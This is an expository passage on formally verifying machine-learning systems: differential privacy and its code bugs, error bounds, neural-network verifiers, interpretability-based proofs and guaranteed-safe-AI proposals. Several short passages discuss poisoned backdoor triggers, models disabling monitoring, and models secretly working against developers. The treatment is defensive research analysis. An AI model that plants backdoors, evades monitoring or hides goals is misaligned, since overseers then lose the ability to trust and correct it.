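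Stronger proofs about the optimiser still don't establish how the network will behave on new inputs. For the perceptron, a very simple classifier, researchers have proved in Rocq that training ends with every training example classified correctly, as long as a flat boundary can separate the two classes. But usually many boundaries can, and they classify some new inputs differently. Even a bit-for-bit proof of training would specify the network only as whatever the procedure produces, so someone would still have to run the network to learn what it does.

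CompCert avoids the problem because the source program already determines what the compiled program may do for every input. In training, the closest equivalent to a source program is the data and the loss, which describe the desired behaviour only for the examples. In *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, Stewart (2017) asked what makes an image classifier "correct". His possible criteria were good performance on a test set, good performance in the real world, and a proof that the classifier generalises to a well-specified range of inputs.

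Verified training code would still help developers explain a bad result, since they could stop looking for bugs in that code and examine the data, the loss and the training method instead. Current specifications of training code don't describe the network's behaviour, but a theorem about a training algorithm can sometimes imply something about the networks it produces. The best example is differential privacy.

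### Limiting the influence of one example

A trained network can reveal parts of its training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Let M be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible networks,

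Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For instance, S could contain every network that reveals Ann's address in response to a certain question. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, training is at most 1.11 times as likely to produce such a network with Ann's record as without it. The inequality holds for every S, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A differential privacy guarantee applies to the training algorithm, not to each network it produces. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm could publish the entire dataset with probability δ and still satisfy the definition, so developers have to make δ very small.

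### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random batch by including each example with the same probability.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve to each coordinate of the sum.
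5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Here is one step for a model with two weights and C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Cara | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| Ann | (30, 40) | 50 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Without Ann, the sum is (−0.3, 0.4). With her unclipped gradient, it would be (29.7, 40.4), and anyone who saw the update could tell her record was included. With her clipped gradient, it is (0.3, 1.2), which is a distance of 1 from the sum without her.

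The noise hides this remaining difference. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 4. If the noisy sum lies a distance t from (−0.3, 0.4) in the direction of Ann's gradient, that result is

e^((2t − 1)/32)

times as likely with Ann as without her. At t = 4, one standard deviation away, this is only 1.24, so an observer learns little. The ratio grows without limit as t increases, but very large values of t are rare, and δ allows for them.

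Each further step reveals a little more. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, provides machine-checked rules for adding up these losses. If C = 1, the noise has standard deviation σ, and each of T steps uses all the data, the rules give

ε = K + 2√(K × ln(1/δ)), where K = T/(2σ²).

With σ = 4 and δ = 1/100,000, one step gives an ε of about 1.2. After 100 steps ε is about 15, which gives almost no protection because it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than three million. Multiplying the noise by ten brings ε back to about 1.2, but noisier updates usually make the model less accurate. Choosing batches at random also lowers ε, because an example has no effect on a step that leaves it out. Despite the loss of accuracy, Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy.

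Sato also proved a guarantee for training with clipping, noise and random batches, in a development of about 18,000 lines. Sato chose a rough guarantee because he or she could not formalise a well-known lemma used for tighter estimates, and reports counterexamples to that lemma. In one, an empty dataset always gives exactly 0, while a dataset with one example sometimes gives a noisy number, so any nonzero result reveals that the example was there. This happens only because Sato's version adds separate noise for each example in the batch. The counterexample does not apply to ordinary DP-SGD, which adds noise once to the whole sum, even if the batch is empty.

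### When the code doesn't match the theorem

A privacy theorem protects nobody if the code adds too little noise. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested a published program that trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 1/100,000. They played an attacker who looks at a network and guesses whether a particular example was in its training data. If TPR is the share of networks trained with the example for which the attacker guesses "yes", and FPR is the same share for networks trained without it, differential privacy implies that

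(TPR − δ)/FPR < e^ε.

Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 networks with one extra, deliberately mislabelled digit and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a network had been trained on the digit whenever its loss on that digit was below a fixed threshold. They were wrong for 0.174% of the networks trained without the digit. Given that error rate, the claimed guarantee meant they could be right for at most about 0.22% of the networks trained with it, but they were right for 4.9%. Even after a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be at least 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

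The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, which divided each example's gradient by 4,096 before clipping. The code calculated the noise as if the division came after clipping, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. An attempt to prove the code correct would have failed, because one example could change the sum by far more than the code assumed. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that a much smaller test, using 1,000 networks and about eight hours on one GPU, would also have exposed the error. They knew of two similar mistakes in other software.

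Such errors are still common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers both times, and checks whether the inputs to the noise step differ by more than the limit assumed in the program. In one library, the code limited extreme values but then computed its result from the original data.

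They also found a leak in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. Opacus divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, which it calculates from the number of training examples. Adding Ann's record changes that number, so the divisor depends on whether she is in the data. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the privacy proofs in many papers cover the noisy sum but not this division, so they apply to a slightly different algorithm from the one that runs.

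The omission matters even though datasets of 10,000 and 10,001 examples give noise levels that differ by only one part in 10,000. Every weight receives its own noise, so an attacker who sees a single update to a model with a billion weights and knows the other records could measure the noise level to within about two parts in 100,000. That is precise enough to tell the two datasets apart. Cebere and colleagues describe the leak as a problem for small datasets, but Wang and colleagues find that it grows with the number of weights. Dividing by a fixed, public number avoids the leak.

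The noise can also be wrong. Programs that generate it with floating-point numbers have caused serious privacy breaches, because rounding can make some results possible with one dataset and impossible with another. De Medeiros and colleagues therefore built SampCert, a library that generates noise with exact whole-number and fractional arithmetic, and proved in Lean that the noise follows the right probabilities. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert in its differential privacy products. The proofs do not cover network training or what an attacker might learn from timing.

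An attack like Tramèr's can put a lower bound on ε, but no number of outside tests can establish an upper bound, which requires a proof. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dishonest training service that follows the private algorithm unless the data contains a secret digital signature, in which case it ignores privacy. Nobody without the key could find such a dataset by testing, so someone has to check the training process to establish differential privacy. Bell and colleagues designed a way to do this without revealing the data or the model. In their test it took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method, but it works only for simple models such as logistic regression, not for deep networks.

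### Error on new data from the same source

Another kind of theorem puts an upper limit on how often a network will be wrong on new data. In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) proved such limits in Rocq for networks that other software had trained to recognise handwritten characters.

The simplest limit rests on two facts. For a single network chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on n random examples is too low by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²). If training could produce any of N networks, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting that probability to p and solving for g shows that, with probability at least 1 − p,

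true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/p))/(2n)).

A network with b bits of weights is one of at most 2ᵇ possible networks, so N can be counted. The table shows the last term when p is 5%.

| Error measured on | Network | Examples | Possible gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,000 weights of 8 bits | 60,000 | 21.5 |
| Training data | 1 million weights of 16 bits | 60,000 | 961 |
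| A separate test set | Any size | 10,000 | 1.2 |

A gap of 961 points is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%. Under this formula, bringing the gap below 100 points for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would take about 44 billion independent examples. Newer methods count the bits in a compressed description of the model instead of its raw weights. They have produced informative limits for language models with up to 70 billion weights, but these limits apply to how well a model predicts the next token, not to whether it follows instructions or tells the truth.

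The test-set version is much stronger because N is 1 if developers finish the network before looking at the test data. Neither version depends on correct training code, because the formula covers all N networks at once, including any that a faulty optimiser might return.

Both versions require that new inputs come from the same source as the examples, with the same frequencies. Suppose one situation makes up one in 1,000 of the examples, and the network always handles it wrongly. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. If the network is then used where half the inputs are of this kind, it will be wrong at least half the time, even though the theorem was true. Stewart noted that practitioners often wrongly assume that a test set represents the inputs a system will receive in use. The assumption is especially doubtful for alignment, because the situations that matter most, such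 as a chance to disable monitoring, may be almost absent from the examples, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately.

### Could an alignment property have this form?

Differential privacy compares the probabilities of outcomes in two training runs, and the error limit compares a sample with its source. Neither kind of theorem describes what happens inside the network or requires a general definition of good behaviour, and a perfectly private model can still be harmful. Several properties related to alignment can be stated in a similar way.

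A proof that the training code is differentially private would limit the effect of poisoned data, such as examples an attacker plants to make the model misbehave when a secret phrase appears in its input. With privacy parameters ε and δ = 0, changing k examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). If ε = 0.1, ten planted examples can make a bad outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, but for 100 examples the limit is about 22,000 times. The guarantee also doesn't prevent bad behavior that the reward or much of the data reinforces.

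Bell and colleagues show that their method can also certify approximate unlearning, which means changing a model so that it resembles one trained without certain examples. Developers could use it to certify that a model resembles one trained without instructions for making weapons. This would not show that the model lacks the knowledge, since it might infer it from the remaining data.

**Closeness to a trusted model.** In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which a system chooses at random from the best fraction q of the actions that a trusted source might take, instead of always taking the action with the highest score. For every set S of actions,

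Pr[the system's action ∈ S] ≤ (1/q) × Pr[the trusted source's action ∈ S].

This is the privacy inequality with 1/q in place of e^ε and no δ, and it also covers harms nobody has listed. With q = 1%, something the trusted source would do once in a million times happens at most once in 10,000. OpenAI's penalty for differing from the original model has a similar effect. If ratings lie between −1 and 1, the model that exactly maximises the formula makes no text more than e^(2/β) times as likely as the original model does. Proving the training code correct would not establish this limit, however, because real training may never reach the maximum.

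A short program could enforce a comparable limit without further training by drawing 100 answers from the original model and returning the one with the highest rating. The program can return a harmful answer only if it was among the 100, so a harmful answer is at most 100 times as likely as in a single draw. This holds even if a bug reverses the ratings. But the protection depends on how safe the original model is, and small risks add up over millions of answers.

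Properties more central to alignment are harder to state this way. A model is honest if its statements match what it believes, so a definition of honesty has to identify beliefs inside the network. A definition of "does what its developers intend" has to cover situations the developers never considered. Nobody has yet defined either property precisely enough to prove that a training algorithm produces it.

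## Can the finished network be checked instead?

Developers can check each trained network instead of proving the training pipeline correct. Compiler researchers call this approach translation validation, and CompCert uses it to check every register allocation without a proof of the code that found it. A good check would reject a bad network whether the cause was a bug, poor data or an unlucky set of starting weights. Such a check requires a tool that can analyse the network and a precise statement of what the network should do.

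A tool called a neural-network verifier usually tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a certain region.

### Bounding the output of two neurons

Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from 0 to 2, and two ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with 0:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x − 1)
output = a − b.

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, these bounds don't prove the property.

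The property is true, however, because the output never exceeds 1. The interval method allows a = 2 and b = 0 at the same time, but a is 2 only when x is 2, and then b is 1. Splitting the input range reduces this error.

| Range of x | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

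The last three rows cover every possible input and prove the property.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on x. Since x is never negative, a = x. Since b is never less than x − 1, the output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the property without splitting. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds like these, adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as possible, and splits the problem when they are still too loose.

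Splitting can take a huge amount of computation. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs 0, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice, good verifiers need to check only a tiny fraction of these individually, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, grouped into benchmarks that were meant to take at most six hours each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The table shows its results on four of the benchmarks.

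| Network | Weights | Property | Time per problem | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Mid-sized image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
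| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The vision transformers are the closest of these networks to language models, which are also transformers. Their designers made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component. Each colour value in an image could change by only 1/255 of its full range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Even so, the winner ran out of time on 77 of the 200 problems. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, is nearly nine million times as large as the larger vision transformer.

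Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems. That result needs confirmation, because the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose a faulty verifier. The competition also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

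Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained this way. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stay correct when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. A wider version labels 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 14% of the test images for the wider network, compared with 7% for the narrower one.

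*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The method is meant to show that GPT-2 predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. It relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment, so its certificates are useful evidence but not proofs. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 eliminated the known errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it cut the share of certified cases at one setting from 54% to 40%.

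### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is a large program that can itself have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the programming agent Claude Code.

Rounding also causes trouble because most verifiers treat numbers as exact. George and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to refute claims that a network was robust. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the original conditions by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet those conditions exactly to overrule another tool's proof.

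The competition's organisers want every verifier to eventually output a proof that another program can check. TorchLean already supports this for some kinds of bounds. An outside tool finds the bounds, and Lean checks them against the mathematical definition of the network, so users don't have to trust the tool.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Proofs about small regions do not show how often a network is right overall. One way to prove that is to run the network on every possible input, but even GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs.

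In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of how a network works. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 16.8 million such lists, so they could also run each network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

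They found that the networks give each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for every increase of 1, then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. The list 50, 49, 49, 49 is a hard case because the 50 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

This structure makes many checks unnecessary. The network averages contributions from each number in a list, so in the list 50, 20, 7, 31, a mixture of 20 and 7 cannot push its output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. If the network is right on every list that ends in 31, has 50 as its largest number, and otherwise contains only 20s or only 7s, it must be right on this list too. The proof therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

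| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate how the parts of the network interact | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because a shorter proof has to assume the worst case for everything it does not calculate exactly. When Gross and colleagues used a cruder limit on one leftover term, some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

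### Why the guarantees weaken as networks grow

These worst-case assumptions add up from layer to layer. Suppose an explanation describes each layer with a small error e, and a layer can magnify an existing error by at most a factor K. Then

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After 12 layers it is about 41, which is useless if the outputs are around 1. The real errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation.

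Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. These networks contain an MLP, a layer of ReLU neurons, which Gross and colleagues' networks lacked. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

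A proof can also show whether an explanation is complete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Researchers had published two conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed and used it to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. Their proof ran only three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements.

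In all these studies, people had to design the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activity of many layers with a single list of features. The test model could write simple stories and had 33 million weights, far fewer than any language model in current use. The method gave meaningful limits for a single MLP layer, but the limits for the whole model were too loose to be informative.

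### Estimates without certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on heuristic explanations, which do not have to cover the worst case. Suppose 10,000 small errors each add or subtract 0.01. In the worst case they total 100. If they are independent, the total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A heuristic explanation treats parts of a network as independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and its estimate changes when someone finds one. If the errors share a cause that nobody has noticed, the estimate may be far too low.

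Sampling (running the network on random inputs) also gives estimates, but a million random tests would almost certainly miss a catastrophic failure that occurs on one input in a billion. Someone studying the weights might still find how such a failure could happen. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC currently aims for a method whose estimates are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling.

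ARC reached this goal for a simple case in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that its method needs substantially less computation than sampling for certain networks. These networks have random, untrained weights, the case where an assumption of independence should work best. Training creates relationships between weights that an explanation of a useful model would have to account for.

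ARC hopes to use such explanations to notice when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that a model secretly working against its developers may perform just as well in training as an honest one. An explanation that accounts only for performance could then leave out the secret plan, while one that covers every irrelevant detail would be far too long. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones. ARC's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

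### What should the verifier prove?

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification. In *CheckINN*, Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues (2022) name two main limits on verifying that a network is robust to small changes in its input. The method works poorly on large networks, and robustness is only a small part of safety. For example, a proof that tiny changes to one photograph of a pedestrian won't change its label does not show that the network will recognise a different pedestrian.

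Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. In ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to avoid collisions, the inputs are five numbers that describe the situation, so researchers could write rules about the correct advice for whole ranges of situations. Early attempts to prove that the networks follow these rules took from seconds to days. The winner of the 2026 competition needed about two seconds for some of them.

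Specifying what a sentence means is much harder. One of the sentence classifiers in the competition has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each question and used a separate language model to turn every version into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing all the versions, and the verifier had to prove that every point in the box gets the right class. A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof would not apply. The box may also contain points that match no real sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

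For a system that acts in the world, the specification also has to include the effects of its actions. In another benchmark, which concerns a controller for a small drone, the designers needed a model of the drone's motion to state that it will be stable. They used a small neural network trained to imitate a drone in two dimensions. The winner settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. Each proof applies to a real drone only if the model of its motion is accurate enough.

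### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using the same structure for powerful AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not.

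The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model the physical world and human harm well enough for such guarantees. For example, it is feasible to prove that a program screening orders for synthetic DNA rejects every sequence on a list of known dangers, but proving that it rejects every sequence that could cause a pandemic would require a model of how unknown viruses behave in human bodies and spread through populations. A wrong model would give a valid proof of something false about the world, just as a wrong model of a processor did for some of CompCert's assembly code.

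Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact and can allow for a range of possibilities, as an engineer does by designing a bridge for more than the expected load. The guarantee then holds as long as reality stays within that range, and the system can switch to a simple, safe mode if measurements suggest otherwise. Supporters can also start with areas where the science is well understood. In one of the competition's benchmarks, networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the known equations for power flow are part of what the verifier checks. The winner proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted six. But the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they allow for do not exactly match physical laws.

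These replies are convincing for a power grid or a drone, where engineers already rely on models and know roughly how accurate they are. They are much weaker for a general assistant, because nobody has equations that predict how a conversation will affect someone, and better verifiers would not provide them.

### Having AI write a program instead

Some tasks do not need a learned network once the AI has written a program for them. An ordinary program can find the largest of four numbers with three comparisons, and a short proof by induction shows that the same method works for lists of any length. For the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, a check that took 34 million operations guaranteed only 95% accuracy on lists of four.

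Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for using AI to produce programs with proofs that people can check. AI agents have since written and formally verified large programs, including a TLS implementation. Users of such a program have to trust its specification and the rest of its trusted base, but not the network that wrote it.

This works only for tasks that someone can specify. Nobody can write down precisely what makes a summary fair, so a learned network still has to write the summary. For some other tasks, a small formally verified program can check what the network proposes. For example, a network might suggest a turn for an aircraft, and the program could replace any turn that would break a minimum-distance rule. The rule would then hold even if the network were badly trained or hostile, as long as the program's model of the aircraft's motion was accurate. But the program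 can block only actions that pass through it, and an AI agent with internet access may have many other ways to act.
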